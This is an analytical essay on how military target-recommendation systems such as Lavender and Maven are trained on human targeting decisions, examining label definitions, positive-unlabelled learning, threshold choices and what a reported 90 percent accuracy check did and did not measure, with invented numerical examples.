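# Training targeting models on human targeting decisions that automation then displaces

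## Where human decisions enter a learned targeting system

A target-recommendation system is software that scores or ranks people, buildings or objects as possible targets for human review. Armed forces have used computers to sort intelligence for decades. In newer systems, engineers supply examples that human analysts have already judged, and an algorithm works out a rule for identifying targets that fits those examples, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The resulting model can process far more material than the analysts could.

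Most public knowledge concerns three systems. According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender, which Israel's military (the IDF) has used in Gaza, gives residents a number for the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. The IDF (2024) rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, whose entries cannot by themselves make anyone a target. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", suggests structures as possible targets. The IDF says it combines large datasets and points analysts to physical objects that may have a link to an armed group. The American Maven Smart System combines data on sites and objects. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models pick out possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and the software frames them in yellow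 boxes on the user's screen.

These systems are already in operational use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Growth on that scale creates a recurring problem because training the model requires decisions that people made without it, and its success removes the occasion for making them.

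### One case, from phone records to a strike

Take an invented case, a motor mechanic of 34 in a city where an army is fighting an armed group.

Before a targeting model is trained, analysts may spend years reading the messages and tracing the contacts of a few hundred men, and conclude that each belongs to an armed group. Each conclusion can serve as a label, the answer attached to a training example. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until these men tend to get high scores and other people low ones. Often nobody has established whether those other people belong to the group. Learning from a list of known positives and a large remainder of unknown status is called positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, believes that Lavender or a tool built on the same technology works this way.

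The mechanic enters the system as raw data: phone records, intercepted messages, chat groups and an address. A person or an earlier piece of software has to decide that a particular phone is his. Every later step depends on that attribution, though it may look like clerical work. The IDF similarly says its own tools draw on material that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized".

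Software then turns the data into features, measurable characteristics that the model can compare across people. The mechanic, for example, shares a chat group with three men on the list, has changed handsets four times in two years and has moved house twice. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) found similar features proposed in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The commander expected people to choose the features at first and the machine to find its own later. Human judgment therefore enters here too, at least at the start, when people decide what counts as suspicious.

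The model gives the mechanic a score of 83 out of 100, which measures how closely he resembles the men on the list. The score can't be read as an 83% chance that he belongs to the group unless someone has checked that 83 of every 100 men with that score do.

An officer has set the threshold, the score above which the system's output counts as a recommendation, at 80. If it had been 85, nobody would have opened the mechanic's file. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," an Israeli officer said of a similar tool in a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. The threshold applies to everyone the system scores, so it may matter more than any single later decision, but it adds no label to any individual case.

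When an analyst opens the file, the law of war applies directly to what she does. Forces may attack only fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target falls into one of these classes, and if in doubt they must presume that a person is a civilian. A resemblance score does not establish whether a target is lawful, and Human Rights Watch objects that the criteria behind such scores come from an algorithm and are not based on the law of war.

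Suppose the analyst reads the intercepted messages and finds that the men on the list call the mechanic about their family cars. She rejects the recommendation and notes the reason. Her entry would be very useful for retraining the model, because it corrects the mistake that the features make likely.

Suppose instead that she accepts the suggestion without ever reaching those messages. The database may hold the same entry whether she read for two hours or glanced at the score. The military says IDF rules require the analyst to independently examine the basis of a suggestion from Habsora, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result. Officers who had worked with Lavender told Abraham that human review was often a "rubber stamp" in the first weeks of the Gaza war.

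After an analyst accepts the recommendation, a senior officer adds the mechanic to the target bank, the set of vetted targets that commanders choose from. The NZ Herald describes this step for Israeli targeting recommendations that an analyst has approved.

The commander decides whether to strike. Even when the target is lawful, the law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it requires the attacker to take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. In Israel, military lawyers must also sign off on every target, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. The commander refuses to strike the mechanic's house because six relatives sleep there. Two days later a drone finds the mechanic alone in his workshop, and the commander approves a strike.

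The records now contain a refusal and an approval for the same man. The evidence about his membership was the same both times, and neither decision was about whether he was a member. An engineer who treated "commander approved" as meaning "fighter" would be training the model partly on how many relatives were at home. Even honest and careful decisions make bad labels when they settle a different question from the one the model is supposed to learn.

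After the strike, an analyst watches the video and records the workshop as destroyed. CSIS notes that Maven's users can follow a strike's effects through surveillance feeds in the same interface where they ordered it. The video is good evidence that the bomb hit the right building, but almost no evidence of whether the mechanic inside was a fighter. Unless somebody later finds documents or takes testimony, the files will continue to list him as a correct recommendation.

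### Counting the mistakes

The mechanic is a false positive, someone the system recommended but should not have. A member of the group whom the system missed is a false negative. The table gives invented counts at two threshold settings for a town of 10,000 people, 200 of whom belong to the group.

| Threshold | Members recommended | Non-members recommended (false positives) | Members missed (false negatives) | Non-members not recommended |
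|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 30 | 80 | 9,770 |
| 60 | 180 | 220 | 20 | 9,580 |

Precision is the share of recommended cases that are correct. At a threshold of 80, it is 120 out of 150, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of all true cases that the system recommends, here 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. Lowering the threshold to 60 raises recall to 90 percent but cuts precision to 45 percent, so more than half of the people recommended are non-members. The model is the same in both rows, and an officer changed only the threshold.

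The share of all 10,000 people whom the system classifies correctly falls only slightly, from 98.9 to 97.6 percent, because nearly everyone in the town is a non-member with a low score. An "accuracy" figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases it counts.

Filling in such a table requires knowing who the 200 members are. That takes a reference standard, a judgment or fact against which to score the system's output as right or wrong. In intelligence work the reference standard will often be another analyst's opinion, in which case both the training data and the test come from human decisions. The column of missed members is especially hard to fill in, because somebody has to examine people the system did not flag.

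### Retraining, and where the next labels come from

Retraining a model means training it again on newer examples. An army at war has good reason to do this because both fighters and civilians change their phones and habits. For example, a family that has fled three times in two months may look, in the data, like people trying not to be found. The easiest source of new examples is the record of decisions that analysts and commanders make as they work.

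But the systems exist to spare people that work. In a book quoted by Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200 complains of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The people who did this work also produced the training labels. Once a system does the searching, they make fewer independent decisions, meaning judgments made from the underlying evidence without knowing the machine's output. Instead, they approve recommendations the system has already shown them.

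If analysts follow the IDF's rules as written, a recommendation system probably increases the number of human judgments, since an analyst reviews every suggestion. But those judgments would cover only the cases the model had picked out, and the analyst would know the model's answer before giving her own. The RUSI commentary reports that the IDF's stated goal for Habsora is a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and the analyst's before a strike, and that the military has not described what happens when the two differ. Disagreements are of more interest for retraining because, if well documented, they could change what the model produces, whereas matches mostly confirm it.

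The dependence on human labels is easier to see in the American case, because the government buys many of them separately. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, said in a contract announcement (NGA, 2024) that Maven's vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". The contract, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, went to the startup Enabled Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Frank Whitworth, the agency's director in 2025, also said that "it takes humans to train the machine", in remarks published by The Cipher Brief.

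Purchased labels of this sort partly solve the problem. A contractor who outlines a truck in a satellite image without first seeing the model's guess has made an independent decision, and the agency can pay for as many more as it likes. But these decisions only identify objects. Intelligence analysts and commanders must judge whether the truck belongs to an enemy unit and whether anyone may lawfully attack it, and the agency can't get those judgments in bulk with money alone.

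Some judgments closer to targeting may also be going into models. Whitworth said in May 2025 that the agency was starting to train the best industry models "on the corpus of NGA reporting", meaning its past publications (MeriTalk, 2025). The agency also circulates AI-generated intelligence under a template that labels the product as "not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. If these products join the corpus, later models will train partly on the output of earlier ones, which over repeated rounds can cause a loss of accuracy or variety that researchers call model collapse. Engineers could use the template label to identify and exclude them.

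Very little is public about how any military retrains its targeting models, or how often. The IDF states that Lavender's database is "regularly updated and its data verified", which leaves open whether any model is retrained on that data. CSIS explains that analysts review and validate machine-generated labels inside Maven, but does not say whether those validations are used as training examples. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* includes plans for a common platform for managing labels, models and detections, which would make it technically simple to use the validations for training. In Israel's case, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

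The claim that strike approvals train the next model is therefore an inference from common practice in machine learning and from fragments like these. A military could also freeze a model after its first training, or retrain it only on captured membership lists and prisoner interrogations, which are less influenced by the model's earlier recommendations. The published accounts do not rule out any of these possibilities.

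## How Lavender's training labels were reportedly defined

There is little public evidence about Lavender's training labels, and most of it comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI targeting tools described the system to Abraham. He published their accounts in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) uses the same six interviews, so the two reports do not confirm each other. The Guardian also had its own sources, but they described how the army chose targets in earlier wars.

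The evidence about the labels themselves is even thinner, because only one source, who had worked with the data-science team that trained Lavender, spoke about who was in the training data. The Guardian notes that the published accounts lack details of the specific kinds of data behind the algorithm. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that covers military decision-support systems, traces most public information on Lavender to reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. In a comment under an article on the legal blog Opinio Juris, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that unnamed sources may be biased and may lack first-hand knowledge. The objection is fair, but the testimony gains some support from the fact that officers who defended the use of Lavender and officers who criticised it describe the system in much the same way.

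Two senior officers had described such a machine before the war, so neither was attacking or defending how the war was fought. One of them, "Colonel Yoav", commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre and lectured at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that locates dangerous people from "a list of previously incriminated people". He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. Abraham obtained slides from the lecture, which show the system rating other Palestinians by their similarity to known Hamas operatives.

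The other officer is Yossi Sariel, the Unit 8200 commander who wrote the 2021 book on a "target machine" under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. The book is weaker evidence than the lecture because it describes what an army could build and never mentions Lavender. Human Rights Watch considers the book and lecture together the best available guide to how Lavender works, but acknowledges that nobody can fully know its inputs without access to the system.

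The IDF says Lavender is only a database of intelligence that analysts had already assessed. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it also said it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In its longer account, last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF adds that its tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach.

The reply to the Guardian is hard to reconcile with Yoav's lecture. Yoav's tool and Lavender may be separate, with Lavender only storing and linking what other software and analysts produce. Or the army may distinguish between ranking people by resemblance, which it does, and predicting what they are, which it says it does not do. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the article Cox was commenting on, Elliott argues that the two sides largely agree about what the tools do but disagree about how officers used them in the first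 weeks of the war.

Outside experts also disagree about the method. Elliott pictures people specifying the attributes of a Hamas member and software finding everyone who fits, which would involve no training labels. A commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point describes ordinary supervised learning from labelled datasets. Human Rights Watch believes Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. The officers' testimony and Yoav's slides fit the last two descriptions better than Elliott's, since both describe a machine that learns from known operatives. But even if the army is right that Lavender is only a database, analysts must have decided whom to enter as an operative, which raises the same questions about how they defined "operative".

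### Learning from a list of known members

In positive-unlabelled learning, a person missing from an army's list of known members may still belong to the group. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the diseases that the patient is free of. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis could still have the disease, because many people with diabetes are never diagnosed.

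Engineers can train an ordinary classifier to distinguish people on the list from everyone else, provisionally treating anyone off the list as a non-member. The classifier estimates the chance that a person with a given set of features, *x*, is on the list. The army already knows who is on its list, so this estimate is of little use by itself. The engineers therefore convert it into the chance that a person with features *x* is a member.

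Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved the relation that makes this conversion possible:

P(labelled given *x*) = *c* × P(positive given *x*)

The constant *c* is the share of all true members who are on the list. A person is on the list only if he is a member and somebody picked him out. The chance of both is the chance that he is a member multiplied by the chance that a member with his features gets picked. If every member has the same chance of being picked, that second chance is *c*.

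For example, if 25,000 people belong to the group and 5,000 of them are on the list, *c* is 0.2. Suppose 6 percent of the people with a certain phone pattern are on the list. Dividing by 0.2 gives 30 percent, the share of people with that pattern who are members.

An army that only wants a ranking can skip the division, because dividing every score by the same constant doesn't change the order. The people who most resemble those on the list are therefore also the most likely to be members, so the method suits a system that ranks a population and then applies a threshold.

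The method can work well. Elkan and Noto tried it on artificial data with 500 positives, a fifth of which they labelled. Using 20 labelled examples, they estimated *c* at 0.1928, when the true value was 0.2. They also tested it on a protein database with 4,906 unlabelled records. They could score the results because they had already checked those records by hand and found 348 positives. An army that wanted the same assurance would have to pay analysts to investigate people who were not on its list.

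The relation holds only under two conditions. Everyone on the list must really be a member, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) calls the "no false positive" assumption. The list must also be a random draw from all members, so that a brigade commander and a teenage lookout are equally likely to be on it. Elkan and Noto call this the "selected completely at random" assumption.

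Human Rights Watch criticises the method for relying heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork", because the status of most people in the data is unconfirmed. Unconfirmed cases do not harm the ranking if both conditions hold, so this goes too far as a criticism of the mathematics. However, the testimony about Lavender suggests that neither condition held.

### Whom the army already knew

A senior officer told Abraham that "we didn't know who the junior operatives were" because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. In earlier wars the army had used the term "human target" only for senior operatives. To put a senior operative on the list, an officer went through a process called incrimination. The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then found out where the man lived and when he was at home. The Guardian's sources said officers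 would discuss such a decision and a legal adviser would then sign it off. These decisions were fully independent and slow, and the resulting lists held a few dozen names.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* also covers Yoav's lecture, and its headline reflects whom the army was looking for in 2021. Another Jerusalem Post article explains that Israeli intelligence could once investigate only top-tier targets in depth. Nobody would have followed up a vague lead on a lower-level member. The article says newer technology changed this, so by 2023 the army may have known of more low-level members than before.

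After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank, which required far more names than it had. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts an exchange from about two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The exchange shows that the older process could not come close to meeting demand, although the figure includes buildings as well as people and so does not indicate how many operatives were on any list.

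If the engineers trained Lavender mainly on commanders and then used it to look for foot soldiers, the training list was not a random sample of the people they wanted to find. Lavender can then rank people wrongly even if every name on that list is correct.

In a hypothetical case, half of the people with one phone pattern are foot soldiers, but analysts have listed only 1 percent of those foot soldiers. A second pattern is common around commanders. Only a tenth of the people with it are members, and the rest are relatives, drivers and neighbours, but analysts have listed 40 percent of the members. The share of people on the list is therefore 0.5 percent for the first pattern and 4 percent for the second. The classifier would score the second pattern eight times as high, although a person with the first pattern is five times as likely to be a member. As a result, the system would pass over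 foot soldiers and recommend commanders' relatives.

The same problem arises outside armies. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write that most data of this kind has some selection bias, for instance because the known cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Engineers can correct for this bias by replacing the constant *c* with the chance that a member is on the list given that person's features. In their experiments, allowing for a possible bias improved the classifiers even when nobody knew how the labelled cases had been selected.

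No public source reports whether Unit 8200's engineers made such a correction. It would have been difficult, because to know how rarely analysts had listed foot soldiers with a given phone pattern, the engineers would have needed to know how many foot soldiers had that pattern, which is close to what they were trying to find out. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at roughly 25,000 to 30,000 people. Combined with the length of the list, that total gives an average value for *c*, but it doesn't show how *c* differs between commanders and lookouts.

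Abraham's sources said that in the first two weeks of the war, officers loaded "several thousand" people into the programs that track targets to their homes, including all the members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, all its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. The army could therefore name many fighters below the rank of commander. It is not publicly known whether the army used these people as examples to train Lavender. If it did, the examples would have resembled Hamas's specialist troops more than its leadership, but they still would not have been a random sample of the whole membership.

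### Civil defence workers on the list

The other condition, that everyone on the list is a member, fails if the data-science source is right. He told Abraham that the team "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely" when it trained Lavender and included civil defence workers in the training data. He also said that Lavender was given data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

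Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so people could work under Hamas without belonging to its armed wing. The IDF's procedure for choosing targets reflects this distinction, since its example of an armed group is "Hamas's military wing". A rescue worker on the government payroll is not a lawful target unless he also fights. Whether someone works for Hamas and whether he is in its military wing are therefore separate questions, and a training label can record the answer to only one of them.

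Another of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who draws no salary from Hamas but "helps them with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether a former member still is one. A person has to decide such cases because phone records can't settle them. Once the decision is in the training data, it affects the score of everyone with a similar pattern of life, including people no analyst has looked at.

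Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli authorities have used broad definitions of terrorism in the West Bank, where the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups". It warns that if engineers used similarly broad definitions to train tools like Lavender, the results would carry the same bias. Because this warning is conditional, it doesn't corroborate the report that Lavender's training labels were loosely defined.

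The source gave no reason for including the civil defence workers. Analysts may have had careful files on too few junior fighters to supply enough labels, and so used a ministry's staff records to get many names quickly, but this is only a guess.

An invented example shows how much effect a few such labels can have. Profile A is a pattern of calls and contacts typical of fighters, and half of the people who have it belong to the military wing. Profile B is typical of rescue workers, who also make calls at odd hours and go to bombed sites, and nobody who has it belongs to the military wing.

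| Profile | People | True members | Labelled positive | Labelled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 22.5% |
| B | 20,000 | 0 | 500 | 2.5% |
| Everyone else | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the labels had been correct, nobody in profile B would have been labelled, and there would be no basis for ranking its members above a baker or a schoolteacher. The 500 wrong labels raise the labelled rate to 2.5 percent. Because the classifier scores people only by their features, it gives the same score to the other 19,500 people in B, whom nobody had labelled.

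While the threshold stays between the two rates, the system recommends only people with profile A, so the mistake has no visible effect. Once officers have worked through those people and lower the threshold below 2.5 percent, the system adds everyone with profile B and nobody else. The next 20,000 recommendations are therefore all wrong, even though mislabelled people made up only a tenth of the training list.

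The Elkan and Noto conversion does not remove the error. In the example, 4,500 of the 10,000 true members are on the list, so *c* is 0.45. Dividing 2.5 percent by 0.45 gives each person in profile B a 5.6 percent chance of membership. An officer who trusted that figure would expect about 1,100 fighters among the 20,000, although there are none.

A loose definition does much more damage than ordinary clerical errors, which are scattered, because it puts the wrong labels on people who resemble one another. If the 500 wrong labels in the example had fallen at random among the million or so non-members, they would have raised the labelled rate by about 0.05 percentage points for all non-members alike, and the people in B would have scored no higher than everyone else.

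Abraham's source similarly argued that even someone who thought the mislabelled workers deserved to die should worry about training the system on their communications, because it would then be more likely to pick out other civilians.

Some of what the officers reported fits the example. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, as it did at times during the war, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". By his account, the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, more than the pre-war estimates for Hamas's entire military wing. The excess alone does not prove that civilians were among them, because the count also included suspected members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

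The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of known operatives. Wrong training labels could cause this, but so could correct labels if rescuers and fighters use their phones in similar ways. A lower threshold would flag more rescuers in either case. Only the army could separate the explanations, by removing the disputed names from the training list, retraining the model and checking whether the rescuers' scores fell.

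### What Yoav said about feedback

Engineers may be able to correct a wrong label in the first training list if analysts' rejections reach them, but mistaken approvals would reinforce the error if they became labels.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Yoav said in his lecture that his unit started from known groups and identified the people close to them. After ranking the results and setting thresholds, it would "use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm". So at least one Israeli targeting tool learned in some way from the people who used it.

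The statement was about a tool that the army used during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, when digital methods helped produce 200 new targets in ten days. Yoav said in 2023 that the army was still using the tool. Human Rights Watch infers that it is linked to Lavender, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

The published reports of the lecture also do not make clear what Yoav meant by "feedback." An officer might have told the engineers that a feature was useless because everyone in Gaza changes phones. He might have rejected a particular man and explained why, as the analyst did with the mechanic who repaired the fighters' family cars. Or he might only have accepted names, which the engineers then added to the list of known operatives. These kinds of feedback would affect the next model very differently.

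He also said that the unit updated its systems 150 times in those ten days. He mentioned the updates while talking about platforms that "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime" and the difficulty of keeping them running, so many of them may have been ordinary software repairs rather than retraining.

Even less information is available about Lavender itself. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters in the first few weeks of the war, before the check that produced the reported 90 percent accuracy figure. The sources did not explain what guided the changes. In mid-2024 RUSI's analyst found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

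No public source shows that the army trained Lavender on officers' approvals of its recommendations. If it did so in the weeks when officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, the approvals would have repeated the original labelling mistake. In the invented example, approving 500 more people from profile B would double its labelled rate to 5 percent, and the next model would rank rescue workers higher.

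## What the reported 90 percent accuracy check measured

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. Until then, officers had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Because of this result, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists in full, without finding out why it had selected someone or reading the underlying intelligence.

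The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 ran the check. The same unit had built Lavender and was adjusting it in those weeks, so the check was not independent.

The IDF's published account doesn't mention the check and gives no accuracy figure. It says its tools cannot be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are". If analysts followed that rule, the 90 percent figure mattered little, because they would have examined every recommendation anyway. According to the officers, the army dropped that examination because of the figure.

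The officers disagree about how much bombing followed the authorisation. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, which would put most of it before the check. Another said that a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked.

### What is not public

The only public description of the sample's size is "several hundred." The published accounts omit the threshold in use at the time, the evidence the checkers used, and whether they could see Lavender's score. They also omit how the checkers counted a man whose file had too little information to show whether Lavender had classified him correctly. There may have been many such files, since the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

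The definition the checkers applied is also unclear. Abraham writes that they confirmed "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere he describes the other 10 percent as people who were not members of its military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. The same ambiguity appears in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview in which the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock describes Lavender's score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to militant groups".

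### Precision on one list

The checkers reviewed people Lavender had already selected, so the share they found correct is an estimate of precision at the threshold then in use. Later writers have often described it more loosely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among Lavender's features, and RUSI's commentary mentions a "10% misidentification rate". Either phrase could be read to mean that Lavender misjudges one Gazan in ten. In a population of 2.3 million, that would mean wrongly flagging more than 200,000 people, several times the number on the longest reported list.

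The check also did not measure recall, because the staff opened only the files of people Lavender had selected. A system that named only the ten best-known commanders in Gaza would get a perfect score on such a check while missing almost the entire organisation.

The 90 percent figure would vary slightly from one random sample to another. If the checkers found 270 of 300 people correct, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from about 86.6 to 93.4 percent. On a list of 20,000 names, that would mean roughly 1,300 to 2,700 errors.

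The interval is calculated as if the unit checked a finished system once. Abraham writes that Lavender's results "had reached" 90 percent, and Unit 8200 was adjusting the algorithm around that time, so the unit may have checked more than one version. If the true precision was 87 percent throughout, a single sample of 300 would have about a 7 percent chance of showing 90 percent or better. With five such checks, the chance of getting at least one such result would be about 30 percent. The sources don't say whether the unit fixed the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance or kept testing until it got a good result.

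### When the threshold moves

A precision figure holds only for the threshold used to measure it. In this invented example, a system scores 1,000,000 people, 30,000 of whom are members of an armed group. The false-positive rate is the share of all non-members whom the system recommends.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 1% |
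| Members recommended | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Non-members recommended | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| Precision | about 90% | about 71% |

Both false-positive rates are small, but they apply to 970,000 non-members. Lowering the threshold adds 13,760 names to the list, and more than half of them (7,760) belong to non-members. An officer who still relied on the 90 percent figure would expect about 3,400 mistakes on the longer list, which actually contains 9,700.

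Abraham's sources described lowering the threshold on days when targets ran short. None of them mentioned a new check afterwards.

The reported size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90 percent figure. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, so 33,300 of them would have to be real members for the figure to hold. Pre-war estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 fighters. Even if the list had included all of them, they would make up only 68 to 81 percent of it. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad could account for some of the gap, and the estimates may have been too low. But the list would still have had to include nearly every fighter in Gaza, so the 90 percent figure probably does not describe the list at its peak.

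Precision can also change while the threshold stays the same. One source said, "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time." A model that relies on phone data will make different mistakes once people change phones.

### Checkers who make mistakes

The calculations so far treat the checkers as always right. In practice their opinion was the reference standard, and its errors affect the result. If *p* is the true precision, *s* the share of real members whom the checkers confirm, and *e* the share of non-members whom they wrongly endorse, then:

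measured precision = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *e*

Suppose 80 percent of the people on the list are members, so a sample of 300 contains 240 members and 60 non-members. The checkers correctly confirm all 240 members but wrongly confirm 30 of the non-members. They therefore report that 270 of the 300 cases, or 90 percent, are correct. This implies an error rate of 10 percent, half the true rate of 20 percent.

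A sample of 30,000 cases would narrow the 95 percent interval to between 89.7 and 90.3 percent, but true precision would still be 80 percent. If the checkers endorsed three-quarters of the non-members, a measured 90 percent would correspond to a true precision of 60 percent.

The check can also understate accuracy. If checkers never confirmed a non-member but failed to confirm one real member in twenty, perhaps because his file was nearly empty, they would report 90 percent when the true figure was about 95.

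Nobody outside the army can say which way the checkers erred. One reason to suspect they were too generous is that they may have worked from much the same material as the model. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even a careful checker who looked up a suspect in the same records could repeat the model's mistake.

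Careful checkers could also inflate the figure if they shared the loose definition of "Hamas operative" that engineers reportedly used in training. For example, a hypothetical sample of 300 people marked as operatives might contain 240 fighters, 30 police officers and civil defence workers, and 30 people with no connection to Hamas. Checkers who count only the military wing as operatives would report 80 percent accuracy. Those who count anyone working for Hamas would report 90 percent, because they would mark the police officers and civil defence workers as correct when these are mistakes the model learned in training.

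The check may also have missed what one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said was the most common kind of error. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb that person at home with his family. A checker who confirmed that the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas would mark the case correct, even though somebody else was carrying the phone. It is not publicly known whether the checkers established who had each phone.

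Other errors arise only after a target is selected. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *'NAZA'*, an article about their documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. If 90 percent of the names were right and the man was at home for a hypothetical 80 percent of strikes, only about 72 percent of strikes would hit a house with a member inside. The accuracy figure also does not count the relatives and neighbours killed with him.

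### The case for relying on the statistics

B. thought Lavender "has proven itself". He had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he said everyone there, himself included, had lost people on October 7.

This argument is serious because grief and anger can make an analyst see fighters everywhere, while a fixed model at least applies the same rule to everyone. But people still chose the threshold and how broadly to define an operative, and B. himself recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Grief and pressure could therefore affect the whole list through those two settings, whereas an angry analyst would affect only the files he reviewed.

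The check also deserves some credit. Drawing cases at random is the right way to estimate precision because it prevents staff from picking the successes they remember, and several hundred cases is a respectable number. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a briefing for talks in Geneva, warned that militaries are adopting AI faster than they test and evaluate it, and checking a random sample before expanding a system's use is better than not checking at all.

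The usefulness of a 90 percent result depends on the checks that follow. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, describe tools like Lavender as only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. For a preliminary filter, 90 percent would be excellent, because analysts could discard the one bad lead in ten after reading the file. But Abraham's sources said that, for junior suspects, the only remaining check on the target's identity was confirming that he was a man, which would not reveal a male civilian marked by mistake.

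Some of the officers defended that trade-off. One argued that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time, and that the army should accept the machine's margin of error for junior militants. Another said the protocol was to go ahead without being certain that the machine was right about a particular person, because "statistically it's fine".

However, an officer can infer little about a particular person on the list from an average. Suppose that a list of 10,000 names contains 8,000 people with very high scores and 2,000 just above the threshold. If 97 percent of the first group and 62 percent of the second are members, the whole list is 90 percent correct, but more than a third of the people in the lower group are civilians. An officer who knows only the average will treat both groups alike. The legal requirements to verify a target, and to presume that a person is a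 civilian in case of doubt, apply to each person separately.

### The missing figure for human analysts

B.'s comparison between a machine and a grieving soldier requires an error rate for human-only targeting, but the public accounts of Lavender don't give one. The Guardian's sources did not say how often the slower procedure of earlier wars picked the wrong person. The IDF says its tools make intelligence analysis "less prone to errors" but publishes no error figures for analysis with or without them.

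The army's old record would be hard to compare with Lavender's because analysts in those wars could spend a great deal of time on each of a few dozen senior commanders. That record wouldn't show how well they would have done with thousands of foot soldiers whom nobody had tracked. To compare the two, the army would have to give analysts and Lavender the same junior suspects and have someone score both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

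Error rates also don't account for the number of targets. In a hypothetical case, analysts who get 20 percent of 100 targets wrong pick 20 wrong people, while a system that gets 10 percent of 20,000 targets wrong picks 2,000. The system's error rate is half the analysts' rate, but it endangers a hundred times as many misidentified people. Ben Daniel similarly writes that unintended deaths rose as Israeli bombs became more accurate, because precision became an argument for using more force. He notes that by November 10, 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That count is not limited to people Lavender selected.

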